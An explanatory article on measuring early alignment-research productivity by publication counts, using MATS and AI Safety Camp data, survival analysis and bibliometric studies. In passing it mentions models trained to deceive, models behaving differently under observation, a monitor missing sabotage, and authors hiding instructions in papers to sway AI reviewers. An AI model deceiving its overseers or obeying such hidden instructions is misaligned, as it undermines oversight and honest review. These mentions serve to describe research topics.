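# Publication counts as a measure of early alignment research productivity

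## What early productivity means in alignment research and why papers are counted

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a language model to deceive in a controlled setting, then test whether a proposed detector catches it. Some of it is closer to pure mathematics. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in its guide for grant applicants, *Our priority research areas*, reduces the subject to two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

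Funders are paying to bring more people into alignment research, and they want to know how soon a newcomer becomes useful. Because usefulness is hard to observe from outside, the date of a newcomer's first paper, which is easy to find, often serves as a proxy.

### Who enters the field and who pays

Newcomers to alignment research have varied backgrounds. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a mentored fellowship, lists undergraduates, PhD students, engineers of every seniority, and policy professionals moving into technical work. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the accounts of 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, consulting and operations, who described the move as the most complicated career change they had made. AI safety is the wider field, which includes policy and security as well as alignment. These different starting points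 matter for any measure of speed, because a PhD student in machine learning, unlike a lawyer, may arrive with half a paper already written.

A MATS fellow works full time for 10 to 12 weeks on a research project, usually in Berkeley or London, under a mentor from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind or from a non-profit. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* programme page, the fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week. A separate research manager tracks progress and helps when the work gets stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. Those who show promise can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of applicants received one. Getting into the programme is much harder. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications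 and about 120 offers for the tenth cohort, in summer 2026, an offer rate of a little over 5%.

AI Safety Camp is part-time and online. Someone with a project idea and some research experience applies to lead a team, the organisers help improve the plan, and the lead then chooses team members from a pool of applicants. In the January to April 2026 round, leads had to work at least ten hours a week, and teams met weekly but otherwise set their own hours. The organisers call the camp ["primarily a learning-by-doing training program"]. Some of its projects aim to pause or stop AI development, and it would be odd to expect a paper from those.

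LASR Labs, a full-time 13-week programme in London, told applicants for summer 2026 that they would write a technical paper in a team of three or four. A paper on a CV therefore means different things depending on where the person trained. A LASR participant with a finished paper after three months has completed the course as designed, while a camp participant with one has done something extra.

Philanthropists pay for most of the training. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists cash donations totalling about $20.9 million for 2025, including about $20.0 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Good Ventures Foundation. MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in an appeal for funding for the 2026 programmes. AI Safety Camp runs on far less, and asked donors for $126,000 to cover the basic costs of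 its twelfth edition, including organisers' salaries and project support. That is roughly the cost of three additional MATS fellows.

Governments and companies also provide funding, though more often for research projects than for training. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The fund's backers include several governments, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

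### Why six months or four years matters

Every funder wants researchers to become useful sooner, but funders who expect advanced AI soon have a stronger reason, because research on making a system safe loses much of its value if it arrives after the system does. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

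A rough calculation shows what such a forecast does to a training decision. Suppose two trainees start in January 2027. One becomes useful after six months and the other after four years. Suppose also that human alignment research stops mattering once AI research is fully automated, and that the funder gives a 30% chance to this happening at the end of 2028 and a 70% chance to the end of 2045. The expected years of useful work are then:

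- quick trainee: 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 18.5 = 13.4 years
- slow trainee: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 years

The slow trainee would have to be about 28% more useful per year to make up the difference. A good doctorate might well achieve that. Doubling the chance of the early date to 60% raises the required gain to only 38%, while moving the later date from 2045 to 2035 raises it to 83%. So a funder's impatience should depend at least as much on what happens if AI does not arrive in the next two years as on the chance that it does.

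The calculation treats every year of work as equally valuable, and people disagree about that. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that it is not obvious that a year of research counts for more when little time remains. In its late scenario, with automation by the end of 2045, the AI safety community has had twenty more years to understand the problem and accumulate resources, although it may lack great opportunities to spend them.

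*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, an older post, warns that many people who drop everything for research that might produce results quickly may lack the research experience to make much difference on that schedule. It suggests that they first write down how likely they think artificial general intelligence is in 2027, 2032 and 2042. Rewarding an early first paper could encourage such newcomers to hurry when they shouldn't.

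### Useful research and the paper that stands in for it

For a funder with these worries, productivity means producing a finding, tool or argument that helps someone make AI systems safer or saves other researchers from a dead end. Time to productivity is the time from a chosen start, such as the first day of a fellowship, to a chosen sign of such work, usually a first publication. Publication can fail as a sign of useful research in three ways.

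Publication comes later than the useful work. Suppose a fellow, Amara, starts in January. By the end of March she has built a test that shows when a model behaves differently under observation, and in April two other teams are running it. She then repeats her experiments on newer models, misses a conference deadline in May, and submits in September. The conference accepts her paper the following January. Judged by her publication record, she took twelve months to produce a result, although other people were relying on her work after three.

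Some of this lag is real research time. When MATS asked scholars about its four-month extension in 2024, they generally felt that ten weeks of the main programme had left them "far from having strong results for publication". They still had experiments to finish, so a count of zero at week ten was accurate. But conference deadlines, which are unrelated to a researcher's ability, also shaped what they worked on and when. About 75% eventually published in some form, whether a paper, a blog post or a codebase, though this figure is rough because the follow-up survey had only 18 respondents.

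*The paper never comes, although the work was useful.* Ben, another invented researcher, joins an AI company and discovers that its monitoring system misses a whole class of sabotage. His colleagues fix the flaw within a week. The company doesn't want to publicize the flaw, so it publishes nothing about it, and after two years Ben has no publications. Someone who checked his record after the first year could not have distinguished him from a colleague who was a month away from publishing, a problem statisticians call censoring.

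A new researcher can get a publication from work that was not useful. Suppose Chloe joins a five-person project in its last month, redraws some graphs and gets her name on a workshop paper about a new test of honesty in language models. She now has a publication four months into her career, but the test turns out to measure how models react to one particular phrase, and nobody uses it.

Late and missing papers make newcomers look slower than they are, and empty papers make them look faster. These errors mostly affect different people, so they don't reliably cancel out. Ben looks slower because of where he works, while Chloe looks faster because her large team had a project nearly finished. A programme that sends its alumni into companies will look worse than one that attaches them to papers already under way, even if the two train people equally well.

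### The case for counting papers anyway

One advantage of papers as evidence is that they are public. A donor who knows nobody in Berkeley can look one up, read it and ask a specialist for an opinion. The obvious alternative, asking people who have worked with the trainee, favours trainees who are already well connected.

Publication lists are also quick to check. A selector who spent one hour on the work of each of the 2,210 people who applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort would need 55 forty-hour weeks, while checking a list of publications takes a few minutes per person. A funder comparing several programmes has the same problem with more people to assess.

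Writing a paper also forces a researcher to state a claim, describe the method well enough for a stranger to follow, and say what the result improves on. This often exposes vague ideas. Many of the scholars in the 2024 extension told MATS that the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work, meaning work an outsider can read and judge. A trainee who never has to write anything up may not discover for a long time that an idea is incoherent.

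A weaker advantage of papers is that funders can compare them more easily than reference letters or job titles, because papers share a form. How useful the comparison is depends on the kind of research. In the MATS stream run by Anthropic's researchers, fellows frequently get further funding and mentorship to finish their projects, which usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. The Alignment Research Center's stream in the same programme looks for people with a strong mathematical background to work on explaining how neural networks behave. First papers from the two streams are unlikely to arrive on the same schedule, so ranking their fellows by speed would mostly reflect differences between the subjects.

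### Three terms: bibliometrics, counterfactual, Goodhart's law

Bibliometrics measures research through records of publications and citations. Its simplest tool is a count of papers. Another is the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of an author's or organisation's papers have at least *h* citations each. In late 2026, MATS advertised more than 215 publications, more than 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59 on the front page of its website. In an earlier appeal to donors, Kidd gave an h-index of 37 and more than 120 papers on the preprint server arXiv.

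The growth is impressive, but it should be interpreted with care. An organisation's h-index cannot fall while its papers and their citations stay on the record, and it can rise for years as old papers alone gain citations, so the increase from 37 to 59 is weak evidence about how quickly the newest fellows got started. The two paper counts may also cover different things, since one counts "research publications" and the other counts papers on a single server. MATS now has seven tracks, including biosecurity and policy, so its totals include a good deal besides alignment research.

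A counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or programme. Suppose a doctoral student joins a fellowship in June and publishes a paper in November, but would have published the same paper that month if she had stayed at her university. The fellowship can truthfully list the paper among its outputs, even though it did not make the paper appear any sooner. This problem is serious for a programme that admits one applicant in twenty and selects for a record of research or relevant skill, because many of the people it admits would probably have done well elsewhere. A paper count describes what happened after the support, so a funder who wants to know what the support changed also needs an estimate of how the same people would have done without it.

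Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a funder announces that it will renew support only for trainees who publish within six months. A sensible trainee drops a risky question about whether a detection method works and instead runs an existing test on three new models, which is sure to yield a paper by the deadline. Another splits one result into two short papers. A mentor adds a struggling trainee to a project that is nearly done. Average time to first publication falls and the funder concludes that training has improved, but the field has learned less than it would have without the announcement.

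Good advice can create a milder form of the same pressure. After the 2024 extension, MATS decided to keep encouraging scholars to aim for publication, and noted that many would benefit from fitting their projects to conference deadlines. That is probably right for a trainee who loses focus, but it gives a trainee whose question needs two years a reason to choose a different question.

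## Measuring the time to a first publication

Amara, the invented fellow from the earlier example, waited twelve months from her first day to her paper's acceptance. Suppose she also put the paper online on the day she submitted it, in September. Counting from the end of her three-month fellowship to that day gives five months, and counting from her application the previous October to the acceptance gives fifteen. The time to publication for the same paper therefore depends on which start and end dates are used.

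Two estimates of time to productivity are comparable only if the analysts measured from the same starting point to the same event, searched similar records and followed people for the same length of time.

### Setting up the clock

Measuring from the first day of a programme is complicated because many trainees already have a paper by then. In a North American survey of graduate students and postdocs, *Overemphasis on publications may disadvantage historically excluded groups in STEM*, 123 of 310 respondents (40%) had published before they started graduate school. How an analyst treats such people can change the result substantially. Suppose 100 trainees join a programme and 40 of them have already published. Within a year, 30 of the other 60 publish for the first time, and 30 of the 40 publish again. The share with a first publication within a year is 50% if the analyst excludes the 40,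 60% if their next paper counts as a first, and 30% if they stay in the total but their new papers don't count.

- If the analyst drops everyone who arrived with a paper, 30 of 60 have published, or 50%.
- If the analyst counts earlier papers as successes, the figure is 70 of 100, or 70%.
- If the analyst looks for a new paper after the start date, it is 60 of 100, or 60%.

A funder usually wants the last of these. Even then, some of the new papers will come from work the trainee started before arriving.

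The end point needs to be defined just as carefully. Chloe, who joined a nearly finished project, published after four months if any authorship counts, but has not published if only first authorship counts. The measured time also depends on whether the preprint date or the acceptance date is used, and Amara's are four months apart.

Measuring the time to a first publication also depends on finding the paper. In *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory*, Way, Morgan and colleagues (2016) used DBLP, an online bibliography of computer science, and checked it against the CVs of 109 professors. DBLP listed around 55% of the professors' publications from the 1980s and over 85% of those from 2011. The raw records therefore exaggerate how much more productive computer scientists became, because part of the change was better record-keeping. Missing records are a more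 serious problem for the time to a first publication than for a publication count. If the database lacks someone's first paper, the measured time runs until the second, and a trainee whose only paper is missing appears never to have published.

Databases also list papers under the wrong person when researchers share a name. To avoid this, Waaijer, Macaluso and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and Longevity in the Publication Careers of U.S. Doctorate Recipients*, kept only people with rare names, which left researchers of East Asian origin under-represented. For a fellowship with 90 alumni, checking each person by hand is easier.

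Finally, the analyst must decide how long to keep looking for a first paper. Waaijer and colleagues accepted one only if it appeared between five years before the doctorate and three years after it (five years after in economics and psychology). This is a sensible way to avoid false matches, but it leaves anyone who took longer out of their figures for the typical wait. A programme that checks its alumni after six months uses a much shorter window.

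### People who have not published yet

A programme that admits a new cohort every few months always has recent trainees who have had little time to publish. Their records are censored, like Ben's after his first year, because observation ended too early to show whether they would eventually publish.

In a hypothetical programme with 100 trainees, 50 joined two years ago and 50 joined six months ago. Ten of the earlier group had published by month 6 and 35 by month 24. Ten of the later group have published so far. The raw share of trainees with a publication is 45%, but this mixes people who have had two years to publish with people who have had six months, so it doesn't measure how many publish within any particular length of time.

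The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method. The analyst divides the wait into intervals and, for each one, calculates the share of people unpublished *and still under observation* at its start who did not publish during it. Multiplying those shares gives the chance of remaining unpublished to the end of the last one.

| Stretch | Unpublished and under observation at the start | Publish during the stretch | Share who remain unpublished |
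|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 6 | 100 | 20 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Months 6 to 24 | 40 | 25 | 15/40 = 0.375 |

The top row includes all 100 trainees. The newer group's records end at month 6, so its 40 unpublished members drop out of the calculation, leaving the 40 unpublished members of the older group. The chance of being unpublished at month 24 is 0.80 × 15/40 = 0.30, so an estimated 70% have published by then.

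In general, the estimated chance of still being unpublished at time *t* is

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where the *t<sub>i</sub>* are the dates on which somebody publishes for the first time, *d<sub>i</sub>* is the number who do so on that date, and *n<sub>i</sub>* is the number who were unpublished and under observation just before it. Using exact dates in the invented case would give the same 70%, because nobody's record ends between months 6 and 24. *From goal to outcome* applies the method to the careers of biomedical PhDs, where the wait is for a first job outside training and some graduates are still postdocs when the data end.

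In this example, the 70% estimate equals the older group's own share, 35 of 50, because the two groups had the same record at month 6. If 20 of the 50 people in the newer group had published by then, the estimate would be 1 − 0.70 × 15/40, or about 74%.

The method assumes that the newer trainees still unpublished at month 6 will go on to publish at the rate the older ones did. We can't check this in advance from the data, and it may not hold if the programme has since switched to longer and riskier projects. If the newer trainees publish at half that rate, 12 or 13 of the 40, rather than 25, will have a paper by month 24, and the true share of all 100 trainees with a paper by then will be 57% or 58%.

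The median wait among only the people who have published understates the typical wait. In the invented case, suppose the 25 later papers arrive at even intervals between months 6 and 24. The median wait among the 45 people who published is then about 8 months, whereas the Kaplan–Meier estimate does not reach 50% until about month 17. The first figure is lower because it leaves out the other 55 people, all of whom waited longer than six months.

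People who leave research cause the opposite problem from new arrivals, because an analyst can overestimate how many of them will publish. Ten of the older trainees might quit for unrelated jobs just after month 6 and never publish. If the analyst treats their records as cut short and 25 of the remaining 30 publish, the estimate rises to 1 − 0.80 × 5/30, or 87%. That figure is an estimate of the share who would publish if nobody quit. A funder who wants to know how many trainees will produce a paper should keep the ten in the denominator, which returns the estimate to 70%.

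### The MATS publication table

MATS's own figures show how much this matters. They come from MATS (2026), a website of 31 analyses of the fellowship's selection data, dated 10 May 2026, with no named author. One analysis, *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, uses a tracker of alumni publications to count the fellows in each cohort who have at least one publication. The counts below are from that analysis, and the percentages and combined totals are calculated from them.

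| Cohort | Filed under ".0" | Filed under ".1" | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 33 of 51 (65%) |
| 6 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) | 57 of 75 (76%) |
| 7 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) | 56 of 73 (77%) |
| 8 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) | 57 of 96 (59%) |
| 9 | 12 of 87 (14%) | no entry | 12 of 87 (14%) |

In cohort 9.0, 12 of 87 fellows had published, compared with 31 of 33 in cohort 6.1. Most of the difference is probably due to the time they had. According to the commentary, fellows in 9.0 had about six months to publish and those in 6.0 had about two years, so comparing the raw rates confuses the effect of the fellowship with the time available.

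Six months may even be an overestimate. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives tentative dates of 5 January to 27 March for the winter 2026 programme. That programme may have been cohort 9.0, since 10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort. If so, the analysis appeared 18 weeks after the fellows started and only six weeks after they finished, and it is surprising that 12 of them had published anything.

The new cohort also lowers any overall average. Across all nine rows, 215 of 382 fellows (56%) have a publication. Without cohort 9, the figure is 203 of 295 (69%). Admitting 87 new fellows therefore lowered MATS's apparent publication rate by 13 percentage points, although it was too early to know how good they were.

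The gap between the ".0" and ".1" columns depends partly on how the analysis groups fellows. It counts anyone who took part in more than one cohort under the latest one, so a fellow who started in 6.0 and continued into the funded extension appears in 6.1. Those fellows had more months of paid research and had also shown enough promise to win an extension. The 94% in cohort 6.1 reflects both factors, and their effects can't be separated using the table.

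The makeup of the ".0" group also changes from one cohort to the next. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an announcement for applicants, says that approximately 75% of fellows continue into the extension. In the table, 75 of the 96 people in cohort 8 (78%) are under ".1", but only 33 of the 75 in cohort 6 (44%) are. So 6.0 contains more than half of its cohort, while 8.0 contains only the people who did not continue, about a fifth. Because 9.0 still contains everyone in cohort 9, the fairest comparison for it is the combined column.

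From bottom to top, that column reads 14%, 59%, 77%, 76% and 65%, for cohorts that are about six months apart by the commentary's figures. These percentages don't form a curve of publication over time, because the share of a fixed group who have ever published can't fall. The drop at the end has to come from differences between the cohorts, gaps in the tracker or chance. Chance alone could explain it, because a 12-point gap between groups of 73 and 51 people is only about one and a half times its standard error. Older cohorts have had longer to publish, yet 5.0, at 54%, is behind 7.0, at 70%.

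Some of the site's commentary does not match its tables. The same analysis gives 12 published fellows for cohort 9.0 in one table and 13 in another. It describes its samples as roughly 50 to 80 people, but the ones it lists range from 21 to 87. It puts the number of tracker entries for these cohorts at 584, but the rows add up to 382, perhaps because people who attended twice have two entries. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans with later publications. Its commentary describes the correlations as "generally positive", but the table beneath the question includes slightly negative ones for cohort 8.0 and none above 0.08. The tables are safer to rely on, and a difference of one fellow in 87 does not affect the conclusions here.

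The more serious limitation is that the table gives no dates of first publication. Without them, nobody can calculate a Kaplan–Meier estimate or tell whether the typical fellow in cohort 7 took five months or fifteen. MATS would need to add each fellow's start date, the date of their first new publication if there was one, and the date when someone last checked for one.

### What studies of other scientists can and can't tell a funder

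Studies of scientific careers in general have much larger samples, but most start tracking people too late to measure the time to a first publication. Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, used the publication database Scopus to follow 142,776 scientists in 38 wealthy countries whose first paper appeared in 2000. About a third stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. These figures can help a funder judge whether a trainee with one paper will write more. They can't be used to measure how long the first paper took, because the study tracks scientists only from that paper onward, and it leaves out anyone who trained for three years and gave up without publishing.

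Other studies go further and include only researchers who kept publishing. *Survivors in science* (2025) requires at least ten publications, including one between 2020 and 2023, and states that it excludes those who quit. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026), a study of co-authorship, requires at least ten years of publishing, and *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes* (Kwiek and Szymula, 2025) requires at least 25.

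These filters remove most of the people a training programme would care about. *Survivors in science* cites a Kaplan–Meier estimate from earlier work that only 29.4% of women and 33.6% of men are still publishing 19 years after they begin. The 320,564 scientists in the 25-year study therefore come from the minority who had lasted longer than most. Among them, half of the most productive tenth stayed in the top tenth over their careers, and almost nobody rose from the bottom to the top. This result describes established scientists who stayed. It is little evidence about which newcomers will stay, and so a weak reason for a funder to back whoever publishes fastest. Even the study's "early-career" stage begins in a scientist's fifth year of publishing, and every slow starter who gave up is missing from the data.

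Computer science is closer to alignment research, and there Way and colleagues tested a belief that many people hold about research careers, that output rises quickly to an early peak and then slowly declines. They assembled about 200,000 publications by 2,453 professors in the United States and Canada and started each clock when the person became an assistant professor. For the 1,091 who had been in post for 10 to 25 years, they described yearly output with two joined straight lines:

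$$f(t)=\begin{cases} b+m_1t & 0\le t\le t^*\\ b+m_1t^*+m_2(t-t^*) & t>t^*\end{cases}$$

Here *b* is the number of papers per year at the start, *t*\* is the year the slope changes, and *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the slopes before and after that change. In the standard story, output rises at first (*m*<sub>1</sub> > 0) and then falls more gently (*m*<sub>2</sub> < 0), with the change coming within the first ten years. Average output across all the professors looked much like this, peaking at around year five, but only about 20% of individual professors fitted the pattern.

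A later study, *Universal productivity patterns in research careers* (2023), gives more support to the standard story. It sorts careers into six shapes and finds that two of them, steadily rising and rise-then-decline, cover almost three quarters of researchers. Rise-then-decline accounts for 65% of senior researchers and is much rarer among younger ones. Few of the senior researchers whose output rose at first kept it rising. Part of the difference between young and old is therefore likely to be length of follow-up again. A researcher eight years into a career may look like a steady riser only because their output hasn't started to decline yet.

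Both studies caution against judging one person by the average curve. Neither helps estimate the wait for a first paper, since Way and colleagues studied professors who had already finished a doctorate, won a faculty job and kept it until 2011. They note that they have no data on people who left before then.

Doctoral students are the best comparison for the early period. *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (Vale, 2015) reports that recent PhD graduates of the University of California, San Francisco took about six years from entering the programme to publish their first paper as first author. That was 1.3 years longer than graduates from the 1980s took, and only slightly less than the average time to graduation, 6.3 years. The six-year figure covers only students who published, so the wait for an entering student is longer, and some never publish a first-author paper.

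In *Graduate student publishing in the United States*, Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio (2026) avoid that problem by surveying current students, including those who have not published. They received 1,712 responses from students in biology, chemistry, physics, psychology, sociology and political science. A little over half of first- and second-year students had no peer-reviewed article. The share fell to just over 40% in the third year, just over 30% in the fourth and about 20% from the fifth year on.

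So half of these students had an article by about their third year, compared with six years in San Francisco. The subjects differ, and so do the publications counted. Vale measured the time to a first-author paper, while the survey counted any article a student had ever co-authored, including any from before graduate school. Since 83% of respondents had done research as undergraduates, there may be quite a few of these earlier articles. The survey also has its own survivorship bias. It compares different students at one moment, and anyone who dropped out in the third year without a paper is missing from the fifth-year group, which raises the share of that group with an article. Only about one in five of the invited students took part.

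Waaijer and colleagues worked from a list of people with doctorates, so they could count those who never published. Between 1951 and 2010, the share with at least one article in the journal database Web of Science ranged from 25% in economics to 69% in astrophysics. However, they could measure timing only for people with an article. The median economist in that group published two years after the doctorate. No median exists for economists as a whole, because three quarters of them have no recorded article.

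None of these groups closely resembles a class of MATS fellows. A doctoral student has several years and may spend the first on coursework, while a fellow has about three months and was chosen over many other applicants. Some fellows are also doctoral students, so one study could record the same person as taking six years to publish a first paper and another could record six months.

Medical schools run research placements of more similar length. *Excited When They See Their Name in Print* reports that 50.2% of nine-month student projects at the University of New South Wales in Australia had led to a publication by 2015. The student was first author on about half of those publications, so roughly a quarter of projects produced a first-author paper. The same article puts the publication rate for programmes of 6 to 20 weeks below 30%.

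MATS appears to do better, with combined rates of 59% to 77% for cohorts 5 to 8. But about 60% of the people in those cohorts stayed for an extension, which under the current terms brings their total time to 9 to 15 months, so the nine-month figure is more relevant for them. The Australian students were also doing a standard part of a medical degree, whereas the fellows had competed for the chance to do research.

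It is better to compare a new cohort with an earlier cohort of the same fellowship at the same age. Cohort 7 is about a year older than cohort 9, so the right comparison for cohort 7's 77% is cohort 9's figure in May 2027, with its extension fellows included.

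## Deciding which outputs to count: papers, preprints and forum posts

Amara's paper went online eight months after she started, and a conference accepted it after twelve. If she had also described her test on a forum in April, a funder who counts forum posts would say she produced something useful in about four months.

### Where the work appears and who checks it

The large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, send each submission to other researchers for review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some use ChatGPT to do their reviews. ICML has condemned this and has banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable verdict from an AI reviewer.

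Researchers who don't want to wait for review post their papers on arXiv, a free server for preprints. Volunteer moderators check that a submission looks like research and fits its category. A first-time author may need an endorsement from someone who has posted there before. AI companies also publish on their own websites, after whatever internal review they choose.

LessWrong is an open discussion forum where moderators screen new users' first posts. Its smaller offshoot, the Alignment Forum, is harder to join. According to Transformer, a writer must earn the trust of existing members, for example by posting good alignment work on LessWrong, and having a job in alignment is not enough. Neither forum requires peer review, though a post can attract detailed criticism within hours.

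None of these checks normally includes repeating the experiments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers and found no independent verification in any of them. With no cases in a sample of *n*, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for an unknown proportion, is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{3.84}{10+3.84}\approx 27.8\%$$

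The practice could still be present in a quarter of alignment papers, although it is unlikely to be common. Only one person coded the ten papers, and the interval doesn't allow for coding mistakes. A conference paper has usually had a few careful readers, but so have some forum posts, so it would be wrong to treat the paper as a confirmed result and the post as a rumour.

### What each record leaves out

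Nobody has a complete count of alignment research by venue. The best figures cover one venue at a time, or mix several together.

NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and mid-2026. A language model used their titles and abstracts to classify 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety, and the yearly share rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Counts varied widely by subject. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, had 657 papers, while AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to cause harm, had nine.

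*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey that includes both papers and blog posts, lists 22 outputs on control for one year. The survey and the conference classification define control differently, and the classification puts each paper under only one heading, so some control papers may be under "monitoring". Even so, a funder who counted only conference papers would probably conclude that newcomers to control are much slower than newcomers to interpretability, when much of the difference is in where they publish.

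The annual survey is broader, but its totals depend on how hard the compilers search. It has about 800 links for 2025, up from about 300 for 2024. Its *Methodology* page estimates that the field grows by around 20% a year, which would have raised the total to only about 360, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The compilers also admit that they mostly capture legible work on problems that already suit a paper. They used language models to process the links, which introduced errors. A reader from one organisation found that all three of its listed outputs had invented titles.

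Academic reviews of the field can be much narrower. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that this excludes arXiv, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. That is a big omission, because about half of the respondents to a 2022 survey of alignment researchers called the Alignment Forum their main platform for sharing research, and a LessWrong post was the most common kind of publication in MATS's 2024 alumni survey.

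Company output is hard to count even when it is public. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. These totals aren't comparable because the OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the DeepMind index only to 2023. A reader pointed out to Finke, the author, that the count had missed a separate alignment site where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts. The count would therefore include nothing by an Anthropic researcher who published only there.

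Searching by topic can instead find too many papers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* tracks arXiv papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The number rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because a technique that began in safety research became standard across the industry. A trainee's paper on using RLHF to make a chatbot write tidier code would appear in that search, so someone has to read the paper to decide whether it is alignment research.

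Some influential work appeared on a forum well before it reached arXiv:

| Work | On a forum | On arXiv | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ways in which Goodhart's law operates | December 2017 | March 2018 | under 3 months |
| How a small network suddenly learns to generalise ("grokking") | August 2022 | January 2023 | 5 months |
| Joe Carlsmith's report on AI systems that seek power | April 2021 | June 2022 | 14 months |

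These examples understate the typical delay because they include only work that reached arXiv. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a widely discussed report from the Alignment Research Center, was still not on arXiv eight months after its release. Any estimate of the delay for forum research in general would have to treat such cases as censored.

### Four success rates for one training programme

AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an outside evaluation of the camp, and its results show how much the definition of success matters. The evaluators looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They chose those three because all were online and far enough in the past for later research to have appeared. (The evaluating firm's directors were camp alumni, which they disclosed.)

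The evaluators estimated the cost per new researcher using two budgets for a camp of 100 people, $60,000 and $300,000. The table applies those budgets to each definition of success.

| Definition of success | People | Rate | Cost per success, lower budget | Cost per success, higher budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any written work on AI or AI safety, including forum posts | 67 of 101 | 66% | $900 | $4,500 |
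| Any publication on AI or AI safety | 48 of 101 | 48% | $1,300 | $6,300 |
| A first publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| A first publication and a plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 8% | $7,600 | $37,900 |

The evaluators gave the second rate as 48.5%, which would be 49 people, while 48 people would be 47.5%. The one-person discrepancy makes no practical difference.

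The second row excludes 19 people from the first who had written only posts or other informal work. The third row counts only people who had no publication before the camp and at least one afterwards, ignoring the camp project and any follow-up to it. This suits the evaluators' main question of whether the camp brought new people into the field. It would be a poor measure of productivity, because a team that published an excellent paper on its camp project would get no credit for it.

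For the last row, the evaluators removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might have moved into safety anyway. This probably excludes some people whose careers the camp did change, such as a machine learning researcher who had never considered safety. The remaining group may also include some who would have entered the field without the camp. The evaluators estimated 5% to 10% for future camps, with 70% confidence, and a headline cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

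They also sent out a survey, and four of the 24 people who replied (17%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If none of the non-respondents would have said the same, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, and each new researcher cost between about $37,000 and $187,000.

A donor could therefore read that the camp costs $900 or $187,000 per success. The budget accounts for a factor of five in that range, and the definition of success accounts for a factor of about 40. Anyone comparing the camp with another programme should check that both figures use the same row.

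### The dispute over academic publishing

In a 2023 LessWrong post that Transformer quotes, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders might need to pay only people who produce legible work.

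Supporters of this view think unindexed work often doesn't reach people who could use it. A consultant who used to write evidence summaries for governments and companies said they almost always left out work that Google Scholar and similar databases didn't list. Indexing can also bring citations. The Goodhart paper in the table above received seven citations in its first year and about 50 more by August 2022.

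Some also worry that forum posts escape criticism because readers may share an author's assumptions and know the same literature. Transformer reports that researchers in natural language processing are frustrated by newcomers to interpretability who don't engage with mainstream venues and so rediscover existing methods. Such rediscoveries could distort a measure of speed. For example, a trainee who posts a technique in her second month would look very productive until somebody noticed that a linguist had published it in 2019. A competent conference reviewer might have caught the duplication, leaving her with no publication to count.

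The article's wider complaint is that a small, closely connected group in London and the San Francisco Bay Area does the research, funds it and judges it. It cites a paper comparing research on scheming AI systems with the ape language studies of fifty years ago, in which researchers saw what they hoped to see. Transformer is tied to this group through its main funder, Coefficient Giving, but if anything that makes the criticism more credible. Conference review would help only partly, because a reviewer can catch an overstated claim in one paper but has little influence over which questions the group studies.

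The first argument against requiring papers is the time they take. One researcher spent 89 hours turning a forum post about agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised agents) into an arXiv paper, and a co-author spent another 20 to 60. The original post had taken perhaps 20 hours to write. Some of the extra time improved the work, for example by adding citations and figures, but some went on margins and diagram software. In total, the conversion took about three or four weeks of full-time work, a large part of a 12-week fellowship.

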